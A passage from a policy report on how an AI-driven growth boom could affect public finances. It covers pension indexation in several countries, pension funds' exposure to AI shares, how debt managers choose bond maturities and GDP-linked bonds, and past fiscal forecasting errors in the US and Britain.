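| United States | Closes about 4% of the 75-year gap | Closes a little over 40% | Closes the gap, but older pensioners fall far behind | Payroll tax falls short while existing pensions keep their buying power |
| United Kingdom | Almost no effect | Pension nearly stops gaining on wages | Pension follows wages | Pension gains on wages if earnings growth is below inflation or 2.5% |
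| Sweden | Almost no effect | Pensions rise about a point faster | Pensioners share the boom | Pensions slow with wages, and the brake applies if enough jobs go |
| Germany | Almost no effect | Pensions rise about a point faster | Pensioners share the boom | Pensions slow with wages, and a quarter of any rise in pensioners per contributor comes off |
| Japan | Slight improvement | Brake works in full and can end sooner | Older pensioners fall far behind | Older pensions follow wages if wages do worse than prices, even when that cuts them in cash, but the brake can't cut them further |

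Sweden's and Germany's rules protect pensioners' relative incomes in a boom, so growth should save their treasuries little. The American and Japanese rules save money in a boom at older pensioners' expense. None of these rules draws on profits. If AI moved income from wages to capital, each system would have to cut pensions relative to GDP, raise workers' contributions, or find money elsewhere.

### When the adjustment began to bite

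Sweden's brake was first triggered after the financial crisis of 2008, when the reserve fund lost about a fifth of its value. Before the cut took effect, parliament changed the formula to use a three-year average of the fund's value, which spread the reduction over more years. The government also cut pensioners' income tax, so the national budget paid for part of the adjustment. Pensions still fell in cash terms, by about 3% in 2010 and more than 4% in 2011.

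German governments have intervened more often. In 2008 and 2009 they suspended another part of the formula that was holding pensions down. In 2009 they guaranteed that pensions would never fall in cash terms, and in 2021 that guarantee prevented a cut of about 3% in western Germany. A later law stopped the standard pension from falling below 48% of average earnings until 2025, and in December 2025 parliament extended the floor to 2031, at taxpayers' expense. While the floor keeps pensions above the level the formula would set, the sustainability factor saves the government nothing.

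Japan passed its brake into law in 2004 and first used it in 2015. Prices and wages hardly rose in between, and the rule that the brake can't reduce a pension in cash terms kept it from being used. Pensions therefore stayed higher relative to wages than planned, which left a larger adjustment for people who retire later. A reform that took effect in 2018 lets the government carry forward an unused reduction and apply it in a year when prices and wages rise enough.

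Governments have also set aside adjustments that favour pensioners. Average earnings in Britain jumped by about 8% in 2021 as workers returned from furlough, and the government suspended the earnings part of the triple lock for a year. An AI boom could put similar pressure on a wage-linked pension, because voters of working age might not accept a 10% rise for pensioners if their own pay had gone up by much less than the average.

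Social Security has the harshest automatic adjustment: retirement benefits are cut by 22% when the fund runs out. Congress has never let such a cut happen, and in 1983 it raised taxes and trimmed benefits to avoid one. These cases suggest that a treasury can expect automatic rules to deliver part of their planned savings, later than planned, and that it should be more cautious about savings that require cutting benefits in cash terms.

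### Longer lives

AI could also lengthen lives by speeding up drug discovery or diagnosis. The Brookings simulation of an AI boom includes longer lives among the boom's costs. This risk is separate from growth, because better medicine could arrive whether or not wages rise.

The Trustees' middle projection assumes that age-adjusted death rates will fall by 0.73% a year after 2035. If they fell by 1.24% a year instead, the 75-year gap would widen from 4.42% to 5.20% of payroll. Wage growth would have to be about 0.4 points a year higher to offset that. By the Social Security Administration's rules of thumb, an AI that added a tenth of a point to annual wage growth would leave the programme no better off if it also made death rates fall about 0.13 points a year faster.

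The Trustees already project a lower life expectancy at birth in 2056 (81.8 years) than the CBO (82.3) or the Census Bureau (83.8). Munnell notes that American life expectancy has dropped to the bottom of a group of rich countries and that weight-loss drugs might help it catch up. This year the Trustees assumed higher death rates than before, which reduced the funding gap by 0.09 points.

Longer lives usually affect pension finances slowly. The difference between the Trustees' slowest and fastest projected falls in death rates amounts to 0.35% of payroll over the next 25 years and 1.44% over 75 years. A treasury would normally have time to raise the pension age. A treatment that quickly extended the lives of people already retired would be harder to handle, because a government can't raise the pension age for someone already drawing a pension.

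Countries differ in who bears this risk. Sweden's formula lowers the yearly pension of each new group of retirees as life expectancy rises, but makes no further adjustment for people past 65. British governments raise the pension age by legislation. The OBR assumes that it will reach 68 in 2037–39, as the government plans, and 69 in the 2070s. The law still sets the rise to 68 for 2044–45, and keeping to that date would cost an average of £6 billion in each year of delay, in today's terms.

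### Funds that own AI shares

Pension systems that save in advance and invest the money gain from an AI boom if profits and share prices rise, but they can lose heavily if investors change their minds. Social Security has almost none of this exposure because its reserves are in special US government bonds. A real interest rate half a point higher would reduce its 75-year gap by only 0.24 points, and the Treasury would pay the extra interest.

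Funds that track the world's stock markets hold AI shares whatever their managers think of AI. In late 2025 seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Many American state and local pension funds keep around half their money in shares and count on a return of about 7% a year. If shares fell by 20%, such a fund would lose about 10% of its assets. If it had held 80% of what it owed, it would then hold 72%. It would still owe teachers and police officers the same pensions, so taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

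Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign wealth fund, keeps about 70% of its money in shares, and Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest holdings. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, estimated in a stress test that a collapse in AI shares could cost the fund about a third of its value. Unless bonds fell too, a loss that large would require shares in general to fall by nearly half, so the scenario is a market crash that starts with AI companies.

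Despite its name, the fund has no pension obligations. It helps finance the government's budget. The spending rule lets the government draw about 3% of the fund's value in a normal year, which covers roughly a quarter of its spending. If the fund lost a third of its value and the government applied the rule immediately, it would have to find about 8% of its budget elsewhere. The rule lets ministers spread such a change over several years.

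Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Funds with decades to invest could wait for a recovery, but a pension fund that has to sell shares every month to pay benefits can't recover losses on the shares it has already sold.

Despite these risks, owning shares partly insures a pension system against a fall in labour's share of income. Pay-as-you-go contributions come from wages, so if AI moves income from wages to profits, contributions fall just as shares should become more valuable. If AI disappoints, the shares lose value, but workers still earn wages and pay contributions. This insurance matters most in countries without large AI companies, because much of the profit would arise abroad, where their governments could tax little of it but could own shares in the companies earning it.

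The insurance has to be very large to be useful. If the American labour share stayed at 58%, Social Security would lose about $110 billion a year by 2035. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need an extra $2.75 trillion to replace that income. The programme's present reserves are smaller than that, so even if they were all invested in shares, those shares would have to more than double in value on top of their ordinary return. Norway can insure itself this way because it has about $2 trillion for fewer than six million people.

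Share prices may also rise and fall at the wrong times to make up for lost contributions. They reflect expected profits, so they may rise years before wages fall behind and drop before contributions recover. In an ordinary recession, shares and contributions fall together, as they did in Sweden in 2008. Competition could also pass AI's gains to customers, leaving shareholders with little even as some workers lost their wages. A broad portfolio is better protection than shares in AI companies alone, because the firms that build AI may not profit most from it.

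A government without a fund would have to raise taxes or borrow to create one. Borrowing to buy shares makes money only if the shares return more than the interest on the debt, and an AI boom could raise interest rates as well as share returns.

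## What debt managers can do when growth and interest rates may rise together

Debt managers do not decide how much a government borrows, but the terms they choose determine how soon a rise in interest rates affects the budget.

### What a debt office chooses

The US Treasury sells bills, which fall due within a year, and notes and bonds, which pay a fixed rate for two to thirty years. It also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose principal rises with consumer prices.

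Short debt usually starts out cheaper. Investors who buy a ten-year note risk rates rising while they hold it, so they want a higher return than a series of bills would give them. This extra return is the term premium. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a panel of bankers and investors that advises the US Treasury, publishes a model of the choice between short and long debt. Its *Considerations for Optimal Debt Issuance* (2025) assumes that the premium will settle at about half a percentage point on ten-year notes and close to zero on two-year notes. A debt office weighs the saving from short debt against the risk of having to borrow again at a bad time.

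About a third of American marketable debt falls due within a year, and the average security has about six years to run, roughly half as long as the average British government bond. With federal debt at 101% of GDP, a one-point rise in rates would add roughly $100 billion to America's yearly interest bill once the Treasury had refinanced that third.

Whether fixed-rate or inflation-linked debt costs less depends on future inflation. On 3 December 2026 the ten-year Treasury note yielded 5.07% and ten-year inflation-linked notes (TIPS) yielded 2.93% on top of inflation, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report. The two would cost the Treasury the same if inflation averaged about 2.1%. If AI made goods cheaper and inflation averaged 1%, TIPS would cost about 1.1 points a year less. If energy shocks kept inflation at 4%, TIPS would cost about 1.9 points a year more,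 probably while the economy was weak.

### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer them more. Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × yearly growth in consumption per person

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future. Gamma measures how fast an extra pound loses its value to someone who is getting richer. If gamma is 1, a person whose consumption doubles values an extra pound half as much as before, and if gamma is 2, a quarter as much. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5% and a gamma of 1, the real interest rate is 2.5%. Three more percentage points of growth would raise it to 5.5%. With a gamma of 2, the same increase in growth would raise the rate from 4% to 10%.

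Companies also push rates up when they borrow to build projects they expect to be profitable, because they compete with governments for the same savings. Pound Sterling Live reports that ING, a Dutch bank, estimates the largest data centre companies could sell $250 billion to $280 billion of bonds in 2026 and counts those sales among the reasons for high long-term yields.

Forecasters disagree about how far rates would rise, which matters more to a treasury than whether they rise. The advisory committee tested a "productivity boom" in which growth is one point faster and the neutral rate, the real rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, is only half a point higher. The CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. With a gamma of 2, rates would rise by two points for each point of growth, and the boom would eventually make the debt harder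 to carry because interest on refinanced debt would grow faster than GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect on the neutral rate.

The one recent precedent is the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%, before growth fell back to its old rate. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) uses that episode to argue that real interest rates are now lower than they would be if AI delivered a lasting boost to productivity.

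### What long-term yields imply about AI

If growth expectations raise real interest rates, long-term real yields should give some indication of how much growth investors expect. In an online post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either AI would probably not transform the economy within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

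*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI as technology that raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real interest rates. People who doubt that they will be alive, for example, have less reason to save. The paper compares yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following ten, fifteen and twenty years, and finds that higher real yields tended to precede faster growth. Professional forecasts from 89 countries gave a similar result. The evidence from the four countries is limited because the oldest series starts in 1985 and the twenty-year periods overlap.

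Real yields have risen, and on 3 December 2026 they were 2.8% for two years, 2.9% for ten and 3.3% for thirty. Those figures imply that investors will lend for years eleven to thirty at roughly 3.5% above inflation. If they were sure that growth would reach 20% a year by the 2040s, they would want a real rate closer to 20%.

But investors who were merely unsure about explosive growth might accept 3.3%. Suppose that an inflation-linked payment of £100 in thirty years would yield 2% in an ordinary future, making it worth £55 today. In a future of explosive growth it would be worth almost nothing to people, because they would already have plenty. A buyer who gave explosive growth a one-in-three chance would then pay about £37, which is a yield of about 3.3%. If the ordinary yield were 3%, a 3.3% yield would imply only about a 9% chance of explosive growth. Nobody knows the ordinary yield to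 within a point, so a treasury cannot use long-term yields to rule out the highest growth forecasts.

Economists have also challenged the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods makes an extra pound worth less, but growth can also bring new goods that are worth saving for, such as a drug that adds ten healthy years to a person's life.

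Caleb Maresca of New York University objects that the gains may go to people who are already wealthy. In his model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe debt falls to near zero and shares return over twenty percentage points more than safe debt. The people who buy government bonds are not the ones getting richer. A debt manager would then have faster growth without higher interest rates, although a treasury that taxes wages more heavily than profits would collect less revenue from that growth.

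The best direct evidence fits Maresca's prediction better than the Ramsey rule. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, updated July 2026) tracked Treasury yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls clustered around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held with any one, two or three releases excluded and with controls for other economic news.

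Under the Ramsey rule with a gamma of 2, the fall in yields around the average release implies that investors lowered their expectations of growth by about 0.05 points a year, which is an odd response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's. Rich households may save most of their AI gains and put some of them in safe bonds. Or investors may think AI will improve the government's finances, which makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Daniel Björkegren, which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That difference would make sense if closed models concentrate the gains and open ones spread them. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot settle the matter.

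Then, in 2026, yields rose by far more than any of these effects. The ten-year Treasury yield went from 3.97% in late February to 5.34% on 30 September, its highest since 2002. A senator who blames the administration's policies for the rise noted in an October letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the CBO had projected in February that this yield would not exceed 4.4% for at least thirty years. In early December, it was still about 0.65 points above 4.4%.

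At a meeting of finance ministers, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the rise in bond yields "a growth story" and noted that expected inflation had not gone up. The EU commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis attributed the rise to government deficits, according to Brown and Irwin (2026) in *What higher interest rates are telling us*. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, agrees with Bessent about growth and notes that American incomes and spending are rising by about 7% a year in cash terms. In November the advisory committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* listed several causes: stronger activity and the borrowing that goes with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate rise. These explanations have opposite implications for a debt manager.

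### Short debt or long

Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, its taxes cover all its spending except interest, and GDP ordinarily grows by 4% a year in cash terms. It can sell a ten-year bond at 5%, with all the interest due at the end, or sell one-year bills at 4.5% and replace them every year, borrowing to pay the interest as well.

| What happens over the ten years | GDP growth | Rate on bills | Final debt ratio with the ten-year bond | Final debt ratio with bills |
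|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4% | 4.5% | 110% | 105% |
| Growth and rates both rise | 7% | 7.5% | 83% | 105% |
| Rates rise, but growth never comes | 4% | 7.5% | 110% | 139% |
| Rates rise at once, growth comes five years late | 4%, then 7% | 7.5% | 95% | 121% |
| AI disappoints, and growth and rates both fall | 3% | 3% | 121% | 100% |

In the boom, the ten-year bond grows from 100 to 163 while GDP grows from 100 to 197, so the debt ends at 83% of GDP. The government keeps paying the rate that lenders agreed to before they knew about the boom. If the government borrows with bills instead, the debt ends at 105% of GDP, because the rate on bills rises along with growth.

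This makes bills a partial hedge for the budget. They cost more in a boom, when the economy ends up a third larger than expected and can yield a third more tax, and less in a slump, when tax revenue is weak. If AI disappoints, bills leave the debt 21 points lower than the long bond does. In the boom they leave it 22 points higher, but that is when the government can best afford it. A government that cared only about keeping its debt ratio steady, and was sure that growth would drive interest rates, would choose bills.

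Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as companies borrowing heavily to build data centres that never earn much. The government would then pay the higher rates without getting any extra tax. Borrowing with bills would take the debt to 139% of GDP, while the long bond would leave it at 110%. A boom can also come too late, because firms build first and raise output afterwards. In the example, a five-year delay costs a government that borrows with bills 16 points of GDP compared with a boom that starts at once.

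Lenders can also come to doubt that the government will repay in full. If they ask for higher rates as a result, the extra interest widens the deficit and gives them more reason to doubt. A government with mostly long-term debt pays the higher rate only on what falls due that year, which gives it time to raise taxes or cut spending. A government that relies on bills may have only months to make those changes.

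The hedge also works best in the country where the growth happens. Silicon Continent's *r without g*, an essay on Europe's position, warns that AI growth elsewhere could raise interest rates worldwide, including in countries that get no productivity gain of their own. Savers can buy bonds in any rich country, so European treasuries would face higher rates whether or not European firms used AI well. The third row of the table is therefore a more serious prospect for them than for the United States, and they have a stronger reason to sell long bonds.

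Long-term bonds are a cheap way to insure against rising interest rates only if a government sells them before investors expect a boom. In 1998, during the last productivity boom, the US Treasury sold its first thirty-year TIPS at 3.625% above inflation. The boom ended and real yields on new bonds fell below 1% in the 2010s, but the Treasury is still paying 3.625% above inflation on the 1998 bonds. A thirty-year TIPS sold today at 3.3% carries a similar risk. If 2026's higher yields already reflect an expected AI boom, selling long-term bonds now would lock in the higher interest cost without guaranteeing the faster growth.

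At the low end of the growth forecasts, the choice between the long bond and bills has little to do with AI. With an extra tenth of a point on both growth and rates, the debt would be 109% of GDP with the long bond and about 105% with bills, and nearly all of that gap comes from the term premium. With twenty extra points on both, the debt would be 19% of GDP with the long bond and 104% with bills. The saving from the long bond would matter little, however, because the economy would be nearly six times as large as expected.

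The strongest reason to sell long bonds is that interest rates may rise when growth doesn't. In the ordinary scenario, that insurance costs five points of GDP over ten years. A government that borrowed half its money in long bonds and half in bills would end with a debt ratio between 94% and 125%, depending on the scenario, which is a narrower range than it would get from either alone.

### Bonds that pay more when the economy grows

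A GDP-linked bond would provide the hedge without the constant refinancing. In the simplest version, the principal rises and falls with GDP in cash terms, and the government pays a small fixed percentage on top. Suppose that percentage is 1%, with the interest again due at the end. Whatever growth turns out to be, the debt ratio after ten years is

100 × 1.01^10 ≈ 110

The government's debt would end at 110% of GDP in every row of the table. The government would not be exposed to a rise in interest rates, and in a slump its debt would shrink along with the economy.

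Disagreement about AI strengthens the case for bonds that pay more when growth is higher. Someone who sees a 10% chance of twenty extra points of growth would expect such a bond to pay nearly 50% more than someone who rules it out would. A sceptical treasury could sell optimistic investors the right to extra payments if growth is very high, and use the money to protect itself against very low growth. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might also want the bonds, since the bonds would pay most if the economy boomed, even if they were out of work.

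If income moved from wages to lightly taxed profits, a government's tax revenue would grow more slowly than GDP, while its payments on GDP-linked bonds would keep pace with GDP. Linking the bonds to tax revenue would avoid that mismatch, but the government could then lower its payments by cutting taxes, and investors would demand a higher return for that risk.

Three governments have issued growth-linked warrants, each to persuade lenders to accept losses on older debt. These warrants pay a bonus when growth is strong but do not reduce the debt when growth is weak.

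After defaulting in 2001, Argentina added warrants to the bonds it offered in 2005. The warrants paid out if GDP was above a set path and growing faster than that path, up to a lifetime limit of 48 cents per dollar of face value. Investors first valued them at around two cents. Argentina then grew by 8% or more in most years and had paid nearly $10 billion by 2012. Each payment came about a year after the growth that triggered it, so Argentina paid for the good growth of 2008 during the recession of 2009. In 2014 the government changed the base year of its GDP statistics. Reported growth for 2013 was just below the threshold, so Argentina paid nothing for that year. Holders sued, and in 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina owed about €1.3 billion on the euro-denominated warrants.

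In 2012 Greece attached warrants to the bonds it gave its lenders, as a concession meant to reward their patience. The warrants could pay at most 1% of face value a year, and only if GDP rose above a path that assumed a quick recovery. The recovery was slow, so Greece never paid, and in 2025 it moved to retire the warrants early.

Ukraine's 2015 warrants were the riskiest for the government. They paid 15% of the value of any growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of growth above 4%, with payments capped at 1% of GDP until 2025. After that, a year of 10% growth would have cost the government about 2.5% of GDP. The warrants also paid out on growth when the economy was only recovering from a slump. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 30% in 2022 and grew by more than 5% in 2023, which triggered a payment even though the economy was still about a quarter smaller than before the Russian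 invasion. Ukraine missed a payment of about $665 million in mid-2025, and at the end of that year most holders agreed to swap their warrants for ordinary bonds.

These cases are little guide to how a bond whose payments also fall with GDP would perform, but they help explain why no large rich country has sold one. Investors would want extra interest because governments produce the GDP figures and revise them for years afterwards, and because the bonds would be hard to resell. A finance minister would have to start paying that interest now, while the protection might help a successor.

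The result depends heavily on the return lenders demand. If they wanted two points above GDP growth instead of one, the debt would reach 122% of GDP in every scenario, slightly worse than the ten-year bond's worst result. An issuer would need a large, regular programme to bring that return down, and would have to sell the first bonds at a poor price.

### What the US Treasury and its advisers have done

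The advisory committee's November 2025 analysis, which doesn't mention AI, tested the Treasury's mix of debt in four scenarios. Its model runs 3,000 simulations over twenty years and compares the expected cost of the debt with how much that cost varies. Debt service in the model averages 4.5% of GDP a year, up from 3.1% in the 2019 version.

| Scenario | Real growth | Neutral real rate | Primary deficit over ten years | Inflation |
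|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3% of GDP | 2% |
| Productivity boom | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Stagnation | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Higher inflation | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3% | 3% |

The committee found that the current mix, which relies heavily on bills, does well in a productivity boom. In the other scenarios, fewer bills and more notes of two to seven years would make costs steadier without raising them much. The boom result depends on the assumption that rates rise only half as much as growth. The committee separately tested a higher term premium with growth unchanged, which adds most to the cost of long bonds. It did not test a rise in short-term rates without faster growth or higher inflation, the case where bills do the most harm in the example above.

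The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's 2026 letters mention AI when describing the economy, but not as a reason to change what the Treasury sells. In the letter that U.S. Treasury (2026) published in May, the advisers described AI investment as a major contributor to growth. The committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* (2026), from August, repeated the point and added that demand for computing power still exceeded supply. It also reported that memory chip prices had risen by about 300% in a year and were starting to feed into the prices of consumer goods. The advisers recommended leaving the auction sizes of notes, bonds and TIPS unchanged.

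That recommendation cannot last long. According to the minutes of the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's August meeting (2026), the Treasury's current debt sales would raise $1.45 trillion less than it will need in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. If the Treasury covered the whole gap with bills, each later percentage-point rise in short-term rates would add $14.5 billion a year to its interest costs. If it used thirty-year bonds instead, it would fix a rate of about 5.4% until the 2050s. Bond dealers expect the Treasury to start selling more notes and bonds sometime in 2027.

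The US Treasury has been buying back long bonds. In August, after ten-year and thirty-year yields reached twenty-year highs, it announced that it would raise its purchases from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation. Rebecca Patterson calls buybacks "more signal than substance" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Treasury's Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market* (2026). The Treasury expected to borrow $618 billion in the last quarter of 2026 (*Treasury Announces Marketable Borrowing Estimates*, 2026), so a few billion dollars of buybacks hardly changes the mix of maturities. On 17 November it bought only $1.18 billion of long bonds against a target of $6 billion, EconoTimes reported.

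Buying back long bonds and replacing them with bills saves money if interest rates later fall. If Bessent is right that faster growth has raised yields, and the growth continues, rates may stay high or rise further, and the Treasury would have done better to keep its long debt.

The advisory committee favours having the Treasury sell fewer long bonds when the term premium is high and more when it is low, in small steps announced in advance. It is warier of adjusting sales in response to short-term interest rates or the size of the deficit, because the Treasury would then be betting that it could forecast better than investors. The same objection applies to choosing maturities based on a forecast of AI's effect on growth. A debt office can avoid that bet by deciding how large a rise in interest costs the budget could absorb with no extra growth, and limiting the share of debt that falls due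 each year accordingly.

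## What it has cost to bet on growth, and to miss it

A government that expects too much growth cuts taxes or borrows against revenue that never arrives. A government that expects too little growth taxes more than it needs to, puts off useful investment, or has no support ready when workers lose their jobs. Governments have made both mistakes in the past thirty years, and official records show roughly what some of them cost.

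### The American surplus that vanished

In January 2001 the CBO projected that the US government would collect $5.6 trillion more than it spent over the next ten years. The CBO's deputy director told the Senate that the agency had raised its forecast of yearly growth by about 0.3 points since July, to a little over 3% (*The Budget and Economic Outlook*, Anderson 2001). That and other economic changes added $802 billion to projected revenue. The CBO also projected that by 2006 the government would have paid off all the debt it could buy back.

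The upgrade came from a productivity boom only about five years old. In its full report, CBO warned that its projections relied on "very limited information" about a few years of faster productivity growth and heavy investment in information technology. It also tested a worse scenario, in which productivity growth fell back to 1.5% a year, its average from 1973 to 1995, and spending on the main health programmes grew a percentage point a year faster. This turned a ten-year surplus of $2.7 trillion, excluding Social Security and Medicare, into a deficit of $0.6 trillion, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Surpluses or Deficits?* (2001). CBO considered that scenario well within the range of uncertainty.

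Republicans used the projection to demand a tax cut, while Democrats said its growth assumption was too optimistic, the magazine Reason (2001) reported. In May Congress passed a cut of about $1.35 trillion, half the projected surplus outside Social Security and Medicare. In October the Treasury stopped selling thirty-year bonds, which it no longer expected to need, and did not start again until 2006.

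The economy had already entered a recession in March. By January 2002 CBO (2002) had cut its projected ten-year surplus to $1.6 trillion and attributed about 60% of the fall to new laws. The government ran deficits in every year of the decade. CBO (2011) added up the changes.

| Federal budget, 2002 to 2011 | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Surplus projected in January 2001 | 5.6 |
| New tax laws | −2.8 |
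| New discretionary spending, including defence | −2.9 |
| New spending on benefits and other programmes | −1.4 |
| Interest on the extra borrowing | −1.4 |
| Errors in the economic forecast and other estimates | −3.3 |
| Result, with an estimate for 2011 | −6.2 |

Forecasting errors alone would have left a surplus of about $2.3 trillion. Congress turned that into a deficit with laws that cost $8.5 trillion, including interest. Many of those laws paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq or responded to the 2008 financial crisis, and had little to do with the 2001 projection. The CBO calls its breakdown a very rough approximation, but the 2001 tax cut clearly explains only part of the swing.

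Slow growth was also a small part of the forecasting error at first. Changes in the economy account for about a twelfth of the gap between projection and result from 2001 to 2006, and other forecasting errors for more than a quarter, mostly because the Treasury collected less tax than an economy of that size had yielded in the late 1990s. Capital gains tax receipts had risen with share prices and then fell with them. A treasury that counts on tax from AI shares, which fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, runs the same risk even if its growth forecast is right.

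Reischauer (2002), a former director of the CBO, put the cost of the tax cut at $1.7 trillion with interest and urged the "utmost caution" in using projections to push legislation. He also acknowledged that the cut had supported an economy sliding into recession, an unplanned benefit.

In 2001, as now, forecasters had to project a decade of growth from a few years of heavy technology investment. The main difference is that federal finances are now weaker. Federal debt was about 35% of GDP at the end of 2000, and the budget was in surplus. Debt is now about 100% of GDP and the deficit about 6%, so an error of the same size would do more harm.

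### Britain's run of optimistic forecasts

British output per hour grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% a year from 2020 to 2024. Through most of the two later periods, the OBR repeatedly forecast a recovery that did not come. *The Missing Link*, from the economic research institute NIESR, attributes the errors to a habit of assuming that growth would return to its average, without analysing why it had slowed. It adds that these errors contributed to missed debt targets.

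The OBR lowered its productivity forecast several times. It cut its forecast of medium-term growth by about half a point in November 2017 and by another tenth in March 2020. By early 2025 it assumed a rate roughly halfway between those of the decades before and after the financial crisis. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025), a report for the Resolution Foundation think tank, argues that this midpoint became harder to defend each year as the stronger pre-crisis decade grew more distant.

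In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. That cut alone would have lowered revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30. But the OBR also raised its forecasts for inflation and wages, and expected more of GDP to go to workers, whose income the government taxes more heavily than profits. Forecast revenue therefore rose by £16 billion overall. Forecast spending rose by more, especially by local authorities and on welfare and debt interest, so the margin on the government's main target fell from £10 billion to £4 billion.

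The government then raised taxes by £26 billion a year by 2029–30. It spent £11 billion of that and used most of the rest to rebuild the margin to £22 billion. The downgrade did not cause all of this, since inflation had offset its cost. Without such an offset, even a small downgrade is expensive. Christensen and Thwaites calculate that a cut of only 0.2 points would open a £14 billion gap in 2029–30, equivalent to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax.

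Forecasts also go wrong for reasons other than productivity. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) found that borrowing in 2024–25 was £65 billion higher than the OBR had forecast a year earlier. Tax revenue came in as expected, but spending overshot because inflation and interest rates stayed high and a new government raised departmental budgets.

Even in its lower forecast, the OBR expects underlying productivity growth to rise from 0.3% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2030, as old shocks fade, planning reforms take effect and AI adds 0.2 points. It expects AI to help less over these five years than computers and the internet did before 2008. If productivity grew by 0.5% a year instead, the current budget would have a £6 billion deficit in 2029–30 rather than the forecast £22 billion surplus. If growth reached 1.5%, partly because AI did more than expected, the surplus would be £59 billion.

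Several economists thought the downgrade was a mistake. *Navigating in the fog*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, argued before the budget that downgrading the forecast would be premature and would force damaging tax rises or spending cuts on thin evidence. Analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics, a consultancy, called it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume that productivity would stagnate forever, and pointed to AI, according to City AM's *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway*.

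The data gave them some support. Official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025. Christensen and Thwaites used tax records to correct the number of people in work and got a rise of 1.6%. They still favoured a downgrade, because productivity figures are so erratic that a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The two-point gap between these measures is also larger than most forecasts of AI's effect, so an early AI boom could be hard to tell from a statistical correction.

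### Borrowing after an oil discovery

Countries that find oil or gas learn that they will probably be richer, though not exactly when or by how much. In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (2017), James Cust and David Mihalyi compared growth after giant discoveries with International Monetary Fund forecasts and found that, on average, it fell short. The shortfall was concentrated in countries with weak political institutions, and it could begin before any oil was sold.

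Ghana found a large offshore oil field in 2007 and began production in late 2010. Its government borrowed heavily and raised public sector pay, and by 2015 it needed an IMF programme. In Mozambique, state-backed companies borrowed about $2 billion, much of it in secret, after gas discoveries. The country defaulted years before it exported any gas from its large offshore fields.

These cases resemble a bet on AI mainly in their timing. Expectations rise at once, lenders become generous, and the government commits itself before the income starts. An AI boom is a weaker basis for borrowing than oil. A government usually owns the oil under its territory and can charge for it, but it gets money from AI only through taxes, and AI profits may arise abroad. However, the United States and Britain borrow in their own currencies and have budget offices that publish independent forecasts, so their governments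 are less likely to run out of money suddenly, though they can still promise too much.

### Missing a boom, and missing the people it hurts

The United States underestimated growth in the 1990s before overestimating it in the following decade. In January 1992 the CBO projected a deficit of $322 billion for 2000, but the government ran a surplus of $236 billion, a difference of nearly 6% of GDP, according to *Uncertainty in Budget Projections* (Winters, 2001), a report for Congress's research service. New laws also changed the budget in those years, but the boom kept surprising forecasters, and the CBO's budget outlook improved steadily from 1997.

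The mistake cost the government little. It borrowed less than planned and reduced its debt by $363 billion between 1997 and 2000. Taxpayers could have had a tax cut earlier, and Congress could have spent more on roads or schools. But Congress passed a tax cut less than four months after the January 2001 projection of a surplus. Much of the extra revenue from the boom was temporary, so a government that had foreseen it might have made larger promises it could not keep.

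A similar error about AI would be just as easy to correct in the accounts. If growth ran a percentage point above forecast, revenue would exceed the plan, and the next budget could return the excess.

The trade shock from China was much harder to correct. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and by 2007 its exports had eliminated up to 2 million American factory jobs. The damage was hard to see in national figures. Unemployment was below 5% in 2006 and 2007 because jobs were growing elsewhere while some factory towns declined.

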